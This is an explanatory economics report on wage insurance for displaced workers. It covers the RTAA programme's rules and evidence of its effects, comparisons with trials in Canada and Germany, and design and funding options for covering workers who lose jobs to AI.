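Wage insurance temporarily supplements the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. Its supporters have favoured it because it replaces some of the pay these workers lose and gives them a reason to return to work sooner. Despite the name, few versions charge workers a premium. The US programme used general tax revenue.

### The formula and the rules

If w0 is the old wage, w is a new wage below w0, and s is the subsidy rate, the worker's income is

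w + s(w0 − w)

The subsidy rate is usually one half.

The fullest record of wage insurance comes from Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA), the wage insurance part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) from 2009. It paid half the gap between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000 (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*). Workers had to be at least 50 when they started the new job, which could pay no more than $50,000 a year. The table applies these limits to four pay cuts, including that of Ruth, the claims clerk.

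| Old pay | New pay | Half the gap, per year | Total payment | Share of two years' lost pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 over two years | 50% |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 within one year | 25% |
| $62,400 (Ruth) | $46,800 | $7,800 | $10,000 within about 15 months | 32% |
| $70,000 | $51,000 | $9,500 | Nothing (new pay too high) | 0% |

Because of the cap, the people who lost the most got the smallest share back. But 85% of recipients never reached the maximum, and the average recipient got about $5,600. The pay limit could also leave someone better off in a lower-paid job. Someone who used to earn $70,000 would collect $110,000 over two years from a $50,000 job with wage insurance, but $102,000 from a $51,000 job without it.

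Ruth met RTAA's age and pay limits but would not have qualified, because she lost her job to software, not trade. For workers to qualify, they or their representatives had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether imports or a move of production abroad had led to the layoffs. Workers at suppliers and customers of affected firms could qualify too. Investigators often had to use judgement to separate the effects of trade from those of automation.

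The new job normally had to be full time, although Washington State Employment Security Department's *Wage subsidies for older TAA-certified workers* notes an exception for people in approved training. Without the full-time rule, a payment based on weekly earnings would cover half the pay someone gave up by choosing shorter hours. Workers also couldn't return to the part of the company that had laid them off, according to Pennsylvania Unemployment Compensation's *Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance 2015 (RTAA)*.

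The two years of cover began when the worker found a job or used up unemployment insurance, whichever came first. In a state with 26 weeks of benefits, someone who found work after 20 weeks had the full two years, while someone who took a year had 18 months. The delay did not reduce total payments to a worker whose pay cut was large enough to reach the cap in the time left. The worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $30,000 needed only one year of payments to reach it.

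### Why it should shorten unemployment

Economists analyse the incentives with a job search model. In the model, offers at different wages arrive at random, and a job seeker decides how hard to look and which offers to accept. The lowest wage the person would accept is called the reservation wage.

Suppose Ruth gets the $900 offer at the start of her search and thinks a job at $1,100 might come up later. She receives $500 a week in unemployment benefits. If she counts only the next year's income, waiting earns her more as long as she starts the better job within about 17 weeks.

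If wage insurance covers half of her lost pay, without RTAA's limits, the $900 job brings in $1,050 a week and the $1,100 job brings in $1,150. The better job then brings in only $100 a week more, and each week of waiting costs her $550 instead of $400. Waiting leaves her better off only if the better job arrives within 8 weeks. With RTAA's pay limit, it would have to arrive within about 4 weeks, because a job at $1,100 a week pays too much to qualify.

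Ruth also has a reason to send more applications, because wage insurance makes any offer below her old wage worth more to her.

Hyman and colleagues set this out formally, first in a simple version where jobs and payments last forever. Write y(w) for income at wage w including any wage insurance, R for the reservation wage and b for income while unemployed. Search effort, e, is the chance of getting an offer in a given period, and c(e) is what that effort costs. The weight a person puts on income one period later is β, which is slightly less than 1. The reservation wage then satisfies

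y(R) − b + c(e) = e × β/(1 − β) × E[max(y(w) − y(R), 0)]

where E is the average over all the wages that employers might offer. The left side is what someone gives up by rejecting an offer of R and searching for another period. The right side is the expected gain from finding something better. Effort satisfies

c′(e) = β/(1 − β) × E[max(y(w) − y(R), 0)]

so people search harder until the cost of a little more effort, c′(e), equals the expected gain from an offer.

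For any R below the old wage, wage insurance raises y(R), which raises the left side of the first equation. It also lowers the right side, because two offers below the old wage that differ by $200 now differ by only $100 in income. R has to fall to make the two sides equal again.

Substituting the second equation into the first shows why effort rises: y(R) = b − c(e) + e × c′(e). Wage insurance makes a job seeker better off, so y(R) goes up. The right side can go up only if effort does, because each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. People therefore accept a lower wage than before, but not a lower income. If the lowest wage Ruth would accept was $1,000 a week, it might drop to $850, which wage insurance would raise to $1,025.

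Actual payments stop after two years, which weakens the incentive for anyone who plans further ahead. An early simulation by Carl Davidson and Stephen Woodbury (1995) predicted that paying half the loss for two years would shorten unemployment by nearly two weeks. In a fuller model by Hyman and colleagues, in which payments expire, the reduction is about six to seven and a half weeks. They chose some of the model's settings to match outcomes under RTAA, including the effect of wage insurance itself. The good fit therefore shows that the theory can explain the results, which is weaker evidence than if it had predicted them.

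### Why the next wage could go up or down

Accepting lower offers should reduce people's pay, but offers also tend to get worse the longer someone is out of work. Hyman and colleagues assume, based on earlier research, that offers fall by about 2.4% every three months. A worker who finds a job three months sooner can then be slightly less choosy and still earn the same wage.

In the model, the two effects almost cancel out, and pay in the next job falls by only $31 to $61 a quarter. In a version where wage offers never get worse, wage insurance shortens unemployment by about 40% less. Worsening offers normally discourage people from searching, and wage insurance offsets some of this because the payment grows as the wage on offer falls.

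The reservation wage matters only for people who would turn down some offers. Someone who would take the first job available will take the same job with or without wage insurance, though perhaps a little sooner because of the extra search effort.

Hyman and colleagues found little evidence that people under RTAA chose easier, worse-paid work because the government covered half the pay cut, as critics of wage insurance worry they will. They also found little evidence that people used the payments to start at the bottom of a growing industry and learn on the job, as supporters have hoped.

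### How other kinds of help change the incentives

Unemployment insurance has the opposite effect on job search. It raises b, so people lose less income by waiting, their reservation wage goes up and they search less hard. The extra time can be useful if it lets Ruth find a job that needs her skills. She also has to pay her rent while she looks, and wage insurance gives her nothing until she finds work. Most proposals therefore keep unemployment insurance and add wage insurance.

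A re-employment bonus is a fixed sum for people who find a job by a deadline and keep it. It encourages a quick return to work but, unlike wage insurance, pays the same whether Ruth's new job pays $900 or $1,200 a week, so some of the money goes to people who have taken no pay cut. Wandner (2016), in *Wage Insurance as a Policy Option in the United States*, estimates that a bonus costs no more than $1,200 per participant, compared with $10,000 or more for wage insurance. But $1,200 is little compensation for someone like Ruth, who loses $15,600 a year.

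People who retrain put off earning in the hope of earning more later. Under TAA, most workers had to train to keep their extended unemployment benefits, which could last up to three years. They needed enough money to live on during the course, and had to guess which occupations would have openings when they finished. Older workers have fewer years to earn back the cost of retraining, which was one reason for limiting RTAA to people over 50.

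A general low-wage supplement, such as the US Earned Income Tax Credit, depends on a family's current earnings and number of children, not on past earnings. It can last for as long as earnings stay low, and it also helps people who have never lost a job. But single people without children get very little, and many displaced workers earn too much to qualify even after a large pay cut. Wage insurance, by contrast, would pay little or nothing to someone who loses a minimum-wage job, because their next job can't pay much less.

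### Why private insurers do not sell it

Hyman and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The first is adverse selection, in which the people most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy. Suppose that 2 in 100 office workers will claim $10,000 each in a year. An insurer would need to charge each worker $200 just to cover the claims. Clerks who have watched their manager test new software would gladly pay this, while people who feel secure would decline. If 5 in 100 of the remaining customers then claimed, the price would have to rise to $500, and more of the safer customers would leave. A public programme avoids this by covering everyone who meets its rules and paying their claims through taxes.

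The second reason is that people can't easily borrow against their future earnings. A lender might otherwise lend Ruth money now in return for a share of her pay once it recovered. But she can't offer her future work as security the way she could offer a house, and the lender couldn't make her earn more. Private student loans have the same problem.

### Four decades of proposals and one programme

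The earliest proposal that Hyman and colleagues found dates from 1984, when Robert Lawrence and three colleagues gave it less than a page in a Brookings book. They wanted to base payments on hourly wages, so that people would gain from working longer hours, but state unemployment systems did not collect data on hourly pay. In 1986 Lawrence and Robert Litan proposed "earnings insurance" for workers who lost jobs to imports and suggested a subsidy rate of one half. They hoped it would reduce pressure on Congress to restrict trade.

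In 1988 Congress ordered a trial that would have raised displaced workers' pay to 80% of their old wage, but the trial never took place. Wandner reports that Ohio and Pennsylvania, which had enough eligible workers to run it, refused to take part because they thought the offer was too small.

Kletzer and Litan (2001) argued in *A Prescription to Relieve Worker Anxiety* that Americans would not accept freer trade unless the government did more for people who lost their jobs. Their plan nonetheless covered full-time workers displaced for any reason from jobs they had held for at least two years. It would have paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 a year. Payments would have ended two years after the layoff, so a longer job search would have left less time to receive them.

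Congress created a much smaller programme, Alternative Trade Adjustment Assistance, in 2002. The Bush administration had considered a randomised trial, which Wandner designed, but Congress opened the programme to everyone who qualified, so there was no comparison group for measuring the payments' effects. Workers had to be at least 50, find a full-time job within 26 weeks and give up TAA training. In late 2005 only 4% to 5% of eligible workers were using it. Some may not have heard of it, some may have preferred training, and others probably couldn't find a job in time.

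RTAA replaced this pilot in 2009 and dropped the 26-week deadline. Wandner had thought the deadline was too long to speed up job searches, since unemployment benefits usually ended after 26 weeks anyway. But more than 30% of the eligible workers who found jobs under RTAA took longer than that, so they would not have qualified for payments under the old rule. More than 30,000 people received RTAA payments between 2009 and 2021. In 2016 President Obama proposed similar payments for displaced workers of any age who had spent at least three years with their employer, but Congress did not adopt the plan.

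TAA's last renewal, in 2015, included an end date. The Labor Department has been unable to certify new groups of workers since 1 July 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*, 2022). People who were already certified and had lost their jobs by the end of June 2022 could still qualify (State of Connecticut, *What should I know about changes to the Trade Act of 1974*).

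Congress has not revived the programme. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 1449, would extend TAA for workers to the end of 2031. A 2026 House bill, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*, would raise RTAA's pay limit to $70,000 and its cap to $20,000, and adjust both for inflation. The worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $30,000 would then receive $20,000, twice as much as before. Ruth would still get nothing, because the bill covers only job losses linked to trade.

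Most recent bills on AI and jobs take other approaches. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, which mainly aim to collect better data and support training. In October 2026, Senate Democrats introduced a bill to expand unemployment insurance (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published forty years after his proposal with Lawrence, sets out "transition insurance" for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

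## Did wage insurance help the workers who had it?

Wage insurance probably helped the American workers who could get it, mostly by getting them back to work sooner. The main evidence is Hyman and colleagues' study of RTAA, the US programme for people aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to trade. Eligible workers found a job about three months earlier on average and earned about a quarter more over four years. Similar programmes in Canada and Germany achieved much less, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

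### Comparing workers on either side of 50

Only people who had found a job could receive wage insurance, so comparing recipients with everyone else would confuse the effect of the payments with the effect of finding work. Hyman and colleagues instead compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after the minimum age of 50. The two groups have much the same prospects, but only the older group could get wage insurance straight away. If employment jumps at age 50, a rule that changes at that age is the likely reason.

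Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. They draw one line through the results for people below the age limit and another for people above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the limit. People who turned 50 while looking for work became eligible partway through their search, so the economists left out workers who lost their jobs within 18 months before turning 50.

Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50 in the United States, and some people who get them stop working. To remove this effect, the economists looked at workers whose TAA petitions the Labor Department had denied. These workers faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance. The table shows how much outcomes two years after the layoff changed at age 50 in each group. The last column is the estimated effect of wage insurance.

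| Change at age 50, in percentage points | Petition approved | Petition denied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | +8.8 | −7.7 | 16.5 |
| Earnings as a share of old pay | +7.0 | −7.1 | 14.1 |

The study by Hyman and colleagues, still a working paper in mid-2026, uses payroll records from 24 states and the District of Columbia. It covers 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms, 28,000 with approved petitions and 48,500 with denied ones. All had lost their jobs by the end of 2013 and spent at least one full calendar quarter out of work. The economists kept only about half of the approved petitions, choosing those where they expected more workers to use wage insurance. Many eligible workers had never heard of the programme, so it could hardly have changed how they looked for work.

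### Back to work sooner, for about the same pay

In the first two years after the layoff, wage insurance raised the share of eligible workers who had a job by 8 to 17 percentage points. The effect then faded and was gone by the end of the fourth year. Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more than they otherwise would have, not counting the wage insurance payments.

Workers just under 50 earned an average of $68,630 over the same four years, but they would have earned about $190,000 at their old pay. Wage insurance therefore helped people recover roughly 15% of their lost earnings.

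The workers just under 50 were out of work for almost 18 months on average before they found a job, far longer than the 20 weeks Ruth, the claims clerk, spent looking. Eligibility for wage insurance cut the average time out of work by about three months. About 80% of people found work within four years, and eligibility made no clear difference to whether they ever did.

About two thirds of the extra earnings came from more time employed. The rest came from higher pay among people who had jobs, mostly in the fourth year, when many of the payments had ended. It is unclear why the difference in pay appeared so late.

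Eligible workers don't seem to have settled for worse jobs. In their first full quarter back at work, they earned about $340 more than ineligible workers, who earned $7,929. That difference is too small to distinguish from zero, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that eligibility lowered earnings by around $900, or 11%. Judging by their size, age and industry, the firms that hired eligible workers paid about as well as those that hired ineligible workers, and this estimate is precise enough to rule out a gap of more than about 3%.

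Three years after the layoff, 63% of ineligible workers who had found jobs worked in a different industry and 51% in a different county. Wage insurance had no detectable effect on either share. The study measures the effect only at age 50, and younger workers might respond differently.

### How the government came out ahead

Hyman and colleagues estimate that the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker over four years, before costs. Slightly more than half of this was saved unemployment benefits, and the rest was tax on the workers' extra earnings. Wage insurance cost about $2,970 per eligible worker in payments and $149 in administration, which left the government about $7,700 better off per worker.

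The economists roughly estimated payments per eligible worker by multiplying the average of $5,600 per recipient by 53%, the share of eligible workers in an earlier survey who knew about the programme. The gains would have covered the cost even if every eligible worker had collected the maximum of $10,000.

The saving on unemployment benefits depends on how long workers can collect them. TAA extended these benefits for people who trained, so the economists counted each month that workers returned to work sooner as a month of benefits saved. Ordinary unemployment insurance usually ends after six months, when many of these workers would still have been looking for a job, so wage insurance for people without extended benefits would probably save less. Even without this saving, the extra tax would have exceeded the cost of RTAA if the estimate of $18,260 in extra earnings is about right.

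The programme was also tiny. Fewer than 3 in every 1,000 people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for it. *Wage Insurance* (2024), the economists' summary of their work in Liberty Street Economics, warns that employers might offer lower wages under a larger programme.

### Is the effect too large to believe?

The effect is surprisingly large for a programme that few people used. About half of the workers eligible for TAA used any of its services, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds among them received wage insurance. This suggests only about one in eight eligible workers of that age ever collected a payment, yet employment rose by as much as 17 in every 100.

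Part of the explanation is that the study concentrates on petitions where more workers probably used the programme. People can also respond to the offer of wage insurance without collecting it. If the offer led Ruth to search harder, she might find a job at her old wage and receive nothing. Among the workers under 50 who found jobs, 32% earned more than in their old job or more than the programme's pay limit. For this reason, Hyman and colleagues measured the effect of being eligible rather than of being paid.

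The true effect may still be smaller than the main estimate. The economists' model of job search predicts only about half the reduction in unemployment that they measured, although their measurement is imprecise enough to be consistent with the model's prediction. Their estimate of the extra earnings varies from about $12,000 to $22,000, depending on how strictly they select petitions with high expected use of wage insurance. The estimate tends to be larger where they expected more people to use it, which is encouraging because the programme should matter most there.

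About half of the estimated effect comes from adjusting for the fall in employment and earnings at age 50 among workers with denied petitions. Without that adjustment, the gain over four years is only about $10,000, according to a chart in a summary of the research by Hyman and colleagues. The adjustment is right only if workers with approved petitions would have suffered the same fall without wage insurance. The two groups differed somewhat. Workers with denied petitions had earned more, were more likely to have a degree and came from larger firms. They also lacked TAA's extended benefits, which might have made disability benefits more attractive to them.

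The disability rules loosen again at age 55, but eligibility for wage insurance doesn't change, which provides a check on the adjustment. Employment among workers with approved petitions fell sharply at 55, by about as much as it fell at 50 among those with denied petitions. This makes it more plausible that disability benefits would have drawn similar numbers of people out of work in both groups. But people may react more strongly at 55 than at 50, so the exact size of the adjustment remains somewhat uncertain.

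Other checks found little wrong with the design. Workers just above and just below 50 had earned almost the same before the layoff and showed no sign of having timed their departure to qualify. Food assistance rules also change at 50 for adults without children, but the government had suspended the relevant work requirement for nearly all of the period. The economists also tried estimating the benefit another way, using the fact that some Labor Department investigators approve more petitions than others, which makes approval partly a matter of luck. These estimates were larger but too imprecise to be useful.

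Workers under 50 also had help, since they could still use TAA's training and extended benefits. Part of the early gap in employment probably arose because younger workers were in classes, which might have helped them after the study's follow-up ended.

### A longer view from Virginia

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same economists, followed displaced workers in Virginia for up to six years. It compared 1,003 people who lost their jobs at ages 50 to 54 with 1,027 who lost theirs at 45 to 49. In the older group, 30% received wage insurance. So did 5% of the younger group, because some turned 50 soon enough to qualify.

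The older workers were more likely to have a job during the first three years, when most of the younger ones were training. After that, they were no more likely to be employed than the younger workers, and they earned the same share of their old pay or slightly less.

This comparison probably understates the benefit of wage insurance. Employment after a layoff falls with age, so workers in their early fifties would normally do worse than those in their late forties. The Virginia study also had no denied petitions to use in removing the effect of disability benefits. Its records omit eligible workers who used no public services, many of whom may have found good jobs quickly.

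Similar results in the long run suggest that wage insurance may be no better than training after the first few years. They don't show that it achieved nothing, because the younger workers had a different kind of help. The national study found that eligible workers were still earning more in the fourth year, but it did not follow them beyond that.

### Canada and Germany

In the mid-1990s, Canada tested wage insurance in a randomised trial called the Earnings Supplement Project, which Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues (2001) evaluated. The offer was more generous than RTAA's. It promised to replace 75% of lost pay, up to 250 Canadian dollars a week, for displaced workers who found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The two years of cover began when workers received the offer, so those who searched longer had less time to collect.

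The trial enrolled 8,144 people in five cities and offered wage insurance to a random half of them. Voyer (2010), in *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*, reports that the offer raised the share who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But 15 months after the trial began, people with the offer were earning 4.6% less on average than people without it, perhaps because some had accepted lower-paid jobs. They also drew unemployment benefits for just as long, so the government saved almost nothing to offset the payments. The net cost over those 15 months was $1,340 per person with the offer.

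Only 2 in 10 people offered wage insurance ever received a payment. Those who did received an average of $8,705 over 64 weeks of full-time work. In focus groups, workers said the offer hadn't made them search harder, but had made them willing to consider entry-level jobs. This fits the prediction that wage insurance lowers the reservation wage, but not the prediction that it increases search effort.

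Germany's programme, the Entgeltsicherung, was open to displaced workers aged 50 and over. It paid half of the lost wages in the first year and 30% in the second, but workers had to apply before they started the new job. Van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan (2016), in *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, sent brochures about it to randomly selected eligible men. The brochures raised awareness of the programme by 20 percentage points and slightly increased its use. The economists found no positive effects for men aged 50 to 54. Because the brochures brought few extra men into the programme, the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of the payments themselves.

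### Did deadlines and paperwork keep people out?

RTAA had neither Canada's 26-week deadline nor Germany's requirement to apply before starting work, and Hyman and colleagues suggest that this may explain why it did better. The Canadian deadline excluded the 6 in 10 people with the offer who didn't find a job in time. Another Canadian programme, the Self-Sufficiency Project, topped up the earnings of people leaving welfare and gave them a year to find full-time work. Its effects on employment and earnings were close to RTAA's, and it also paid for itself. But people leaving welfare are very different from displaced workers, so this comparison is only suggestive.

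The deadline probably doesn't explain everything. Most of the increase in job-finding under RTAA was among people who had been out of work for only one full calendar quarter, and many of them would probably have met a 26-week deadline anyway. A deadline also doesn't easily explain why Canadians who had the offer ended up earning less than those who didn't.

Wage insurance may have shortened unemployment more in the United States than in Canada partly because American workers otherwise had more reason to stay out of work. Americans under 50 could spend much longer on benefits while they trained, whereas Canadians without the offer had ordinary unemployment benefits. Hyman and colleagues tested part of this idea by cutting unemployment benefits in their model from ten quarters to two. The predicted effect of wage insurance shrank by no more than 6.7%, but the model doesn't include training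 courses or what workers later gain from them.

Lack of awareness was only part of the problem in Germany, where use of the programme stayed low even after the brochures. Earlier German research, which Hyman and colleagues review, found that job placement agencies did little to promote programmes for older workers. Applicants also had trouble getting approval for jobs that no collective agreement covered. Paying eligible workers automatically from payroll records would avoid most of these obstacles, but it wouldn't help people who can't find a job.

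### What Trade Adjustment Assistance achieved

Wage insurance was only a small part of TAA's spending. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history of TAA from a Washington think tank, describes how few of the intended workers the programme reached. Between 1962 and late 1969, officials approved no applications. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and in 1980 nearly 700,000 workers qualified. The Reagan administration then applied the rules much more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to under 15% in each of the next two years.

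The programme also didn't expand to match the job losses from the China shock. Chinese competition may have eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. By 2021 it had only 21,286 participants. It spent $441 million on them, or about $20,700 each, so its budget was small mainly because it served few people.

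There is more disagreement about whether the training worked. A 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica for the Labor Department compared participants with similar unemployed people outside the programme. After four years, participants had roughly caught up in employment and earnings, but they had not made up the income they lost while training. Mathematica put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant.

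Benjamin Hyman, one of the economists behind the wage insurance study, reached the opposite conclusion in 2018 by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones. Those who trained gave up about $10,000 in earnings during their courses but went on to earn about $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded in states where training was short.

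Hyman's estimate seems more reliable because an investigator's leniency has little to do with a worker's job prospects, whereas people who chose to enrol may have had worse prospects than Mathematica's comparison group. Mathematica's study also stopped after four years, too soon to capture all the benefits of training, and covered the Great Recession, when even well-trained people struggled to find work. Hyman calculates that TAA training produced about $2.70 in benefits for each dollar of net public spending, much more than most job training for adults.

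Investigating each petition also took time. Congress set a 60-day limit for decisions in 1974, but Equitable Growth reports that even workers who qualified often waited months or years between losing their jobs and using TAA's services. Delay is especially damaging for wage insurance. Workers deciding whether to take a lower-paid job while their petition is pending can't count on the payments, so the payments are less likely to influence their decision.

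## How would wage insurance for AI displacement be designed, and what would it cost?

The simplest design would cover all displaced workers, whatever the cause, and pay half of their lost wages for up to two years, subject to a cap. If a million people each collected as much as the average recipient did under RTAA, the US programme for older workers who lost jobs to trade, the payments would total $5.6 billion. Extra tax revenue and savings on unemployment benefits would offset some of that, and a higher cap would add to it.

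Several recent proposals include wage insurance but leave many of the details open. Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, recommends it in a policy framework that matches responses to the unemployment rate. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes benefits, including wage insurance, that would rise automatically when AI displaces enough people, according to The Next Web (2026). *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) outlines an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that combines wage insurance with retraining and longer unemployment benefits. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes federal payments for workers above a certain age.

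| Proposal | Must AI have caused the job loss? | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No such condition | Capped and temporary; the government pays |
| Horwitz and Moller | Yes | Temporary, with an unspecified age limit; taxes on investment income pay |
| Marinescu | Yes | Comes with retraining and longer unemployment benefits |
| OpenAI | Benefits rise when AI displacement across the economy passes a threshold | Increases phase out when conditions stabilise |

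### Should workers have to show that AI cost them their job?

TAA, the wider programme that included RTAA, covered only job losses caused by trade, and this restriction worked poorly. In the 1960s, workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their layoff, and for years nobody qualified, according to Equitable Growth. Over the programme's whole history, officials certified 60.6% of petitions, Hyman and colleagues report. Investigators could subpoena a company's records, but they still had to use judgement to separate the effects of trade from those of automation.

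Tracing a layoff to AI would probably be harder. Customs officers record imports, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how firms use AI. Ruth, the claims clerk, is a fairly clear case, because her employer bought a system that does her work and then cut forty jobs. But suppose a bank starts translating its own documents with AI and drops its translation agency. The agency then lays off ten translators, though it hasn't bought any AI itself. An investigator would have to find out why the bank left, and the bank might have cut its translation budget anyway.

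The government could ask employers whether AI caused a layoff, but their answers would depend on what they stood to gain. An employer that had to pay a levy on AI layoffs would have reason to blame weak demand, while one that paid nothing might blame AI for every layoff so that its former staff could collect wage insurance.

Limiting eligibility to workers who lost their jobs because of AI would keep the programme small. Employers attributed about 142,000 announced job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Even if all of those workers collected RTAA's average payment, the total would be only $0.8 billion.

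Helping people who lose jobs to AI might also reduce opposition to the technology. Equitable Growth cites research in which requests for tariff protection were less likely to come from counties with more successful TAA petitions, while rejected petitions had no such effect. In another study, when jobs were lost to foreign competition, the governing party lost more votes in places where officials had rejected a larger share of applicants. An eligibility test that many people fail could therefore add to resentment.

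Limiting wage insurance to AI displacement would also treat similar people differently. If a bank lays off an analyst because of AI and a cashier because it is closing a branch, the analyst could get wage insurance and the cashier nothing, even if the cashier earned less. Equitable Growth favours broad support for all displaced workers, with extra help for people who face unusual difficulties because of AI.

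As a compromise, the government could assume that anyone who loses a job in a listed high-risk occupation qualifies. That would spare investigators most of the work, but officials would have to keep updating the list as AI improved, and workers in occupations just outside it would lose out.

Covering every displaced worker seems better. Wage insurance pays only people whose wages have fallen, and state unemployment offices already decide whether someone lost a job through no fault of their own. The government would still have to watch for resignations that a friendly manager reports as layoffs. US employers have some reason to refuse such requests, because they generally pay more unemployment tax when more of their former staff claim benefits.

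OpenAI's approach depends on displacement across the economy, so it avoids judging individual cases. But the government would need a reliable measure of how many people AI has displaced, which nobody has yet. People who lost their jobs shortly before the threshold was reached might also get less than those who lost them shortly after. Anthropic would use the unemployment rate to decide when to bring in stronger measures, but it considers wage insurance worth adopting at about 5% unemployment. That suits wage insurance better than waiting for higher unemployment, since many displaced workers can take pay cuts while unemployment stays low.

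### Who should be old enough?

Some evidence supports an age limit like RTAA's minimum of 50. Hyman and colleagues cite a review of many studies, which found that employment programmes such as training tend to help older workers less. Horwitz and Moller give the example of a 56-year-old who finds work after automation but at much lower pay.

But a 45-year-old in Ruth's job could take the same pay cut and might have children to support. The main argument for including younger workers is fairness, because the RTAA study measured the effects only at age 50. Younger people have more to gain from retraining, and wage insurance could lead some of them to take a job instead. A trial could test whether it does. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommends that governments design and pilot wage insurance while AI's effect on jobs is still uncertain.

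Any age limit should be based on the worker's age at layoff. RTAA used the worker's age at the start of the new job, so a worker two months short of 50 could gain thousands of dollars by delaying the start date.

Even without an age limit, wage insurance would do nothing for young people who can't find a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure. Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, which supported people leaving welfare, used a formula that doesn't require one. It paid half the gap between a person's earnings and a fixed benchmark. With a benchmark of $45,000, a graduate who earned $35,000 would receive $5,000 a year. But if the payments were open to everyone, they would also go to millions of low-paid people who had never lost a job, and the program would cost much more.

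### How much should it pay, and for how long?

RTAA's limits suited factory workers better than office workers. A marketing manager whose salary fell from $120,000 to $70,000 would have received nothing, because the new job paid more than the $50,000 limit. The $55,000 limit that Congress set for 2009 to 2011 would also have excluded the manager.

If Congress applied the House bill's limits to people who lose jobs to AI, workers could earn no more than $70,000 in their new job and receive no more than $20,000 in total. The manager would just qualify and would recover $20,000 of the $100,000 lost over two years. With a new salary of $71,000, the manager would get nothing.

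A cap on payments limits the cost without creating this sudden cut-off, so a separate pay limit seems unnecessary. Some taxpayers may object to supplementing a salary of $70,000 when many people earn less and get no help. A government that shares this concern could reduce the payments gradually as the new wage rises.

The cap also changes people's incentives. With a $10,000 cap and no pay limit, the manager would collect $10,000 in total whether the new job paid $70,000 or $80,000, so wage insurance would work like a re-employment bonus. If the insurance replaced half the lost pay, the manager would use up the $10,000 in less than five months. Limiting payments to about $417 a month would spread the same sum over two years.

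For people below the cap, the subsidy rate matters more. At the Canadian trial's rate of 75%, Ruth would get $225 a week instead of $150. But a job that paid $200 a week more would raise her income by only $50, so she would have little reason to wait for it. Germany's falling rate would give her $150 a week in the first year and $90 in the second. This would cost less than two years at 50%, and the payments would end less abruptly.

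Wage losses can last much longer than two years. Without a cap, replacing half of Ruth's lost wages for four years would give her $31,200, instead of $15,600 over two years. Doubling the payments probably wouldn't get her back to work twice as fast, so the savings would not double with the cost. A longer programme is easier to defend as compensation than as a way to shorten unemployment.

### Should there be a deadline for finding work?

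A deadline for finding a new job gives people a strong reason to search quickly and limits how many can collect wage insurance. It also excludes the people who have the most trouble finding work. Workers whose whole occupation is shrinking may need longer than the 26 weeks that Canada's trial and the first US programme allowed.

RTAA was less strict, since people who were still searching when their unemployment insurance ran out lost only part of their two years of cover. Its rule would also become more lenient in a recession if Congress extended unemployment benefits. If benefits lasted 52 weeks instead of 26, someone who took a year to find a job would keep the full two years of cover instead of 18 months. The extension would weaken the pressure to search, but at a time when there are fewer jobs to find.

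If Ruth needed a nine-month course to qualify for a better job, RTAA's eligibility period would start before she finished. The government could pause that period during an approved course so that she wouldn't lose part of her wage insurance by training.

### Automatic payment or application?

Workers had to claim RTAA payments themselves, and many never heard of the program. After Congress cut back the broader TAA program in 1981, one expert thought applications had fallen partly because workers believed it no longer existed, according to Equitable Growth.

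States already collect earnings records from employers every quarter, so they could identify displaced workers whose earnings had fallen and pay them without requiring an application. But the records arrive after the quarter has ended, and most states don't collect hours. A state can't tell from quarterly earnings alone whether a worker took a lower hourly wage or chose to work fewer hours.

An automatic payment also can't influence a job search if people learn about it only after they've taken a job. The state would do better to enrol people when they first claim unemployment insurance and show them what they would receive at different wages. Ruth would then know from her first week that the $900 clinic job would bring in $1,050. Once she started, she could send in payslips to confirm her hours.

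Asking the clinic instead might be simpler, but the clinic would then learn that she gets a subsidy and might offer her less. Hyman and colleagues note that RTAA paid workers without their employers' knowledge or involvement.

All of this depends on better computer systems. Anthropic points out that many states run unemployment insurance on old systems that were overwhelmed during the pandemic. Those states took months to introduce emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

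### Who should pay?

General taxes paid for RTAA, and Anthropic also wants the government to fund wage insurance. Anthropic cites the finding that RTAA paid for itself, but acknowledges the weaker evidence from Canada and Germany. If a new programme saved less than it cost, taxpayers, including workers who gain little from AI, would cover the difference.

Horwitz and Moller would instead tax capital gains and dividends more like wages, which they estimate would raise about $40 billion a year. They would also end a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited an asset, which could raise more than $200 billion over ten years, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate they cite. This money would also have to pay for their training and unemployment insurance plans. Investors who made money from AI would pay these taxes, but so would people whose gains came from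 something else.

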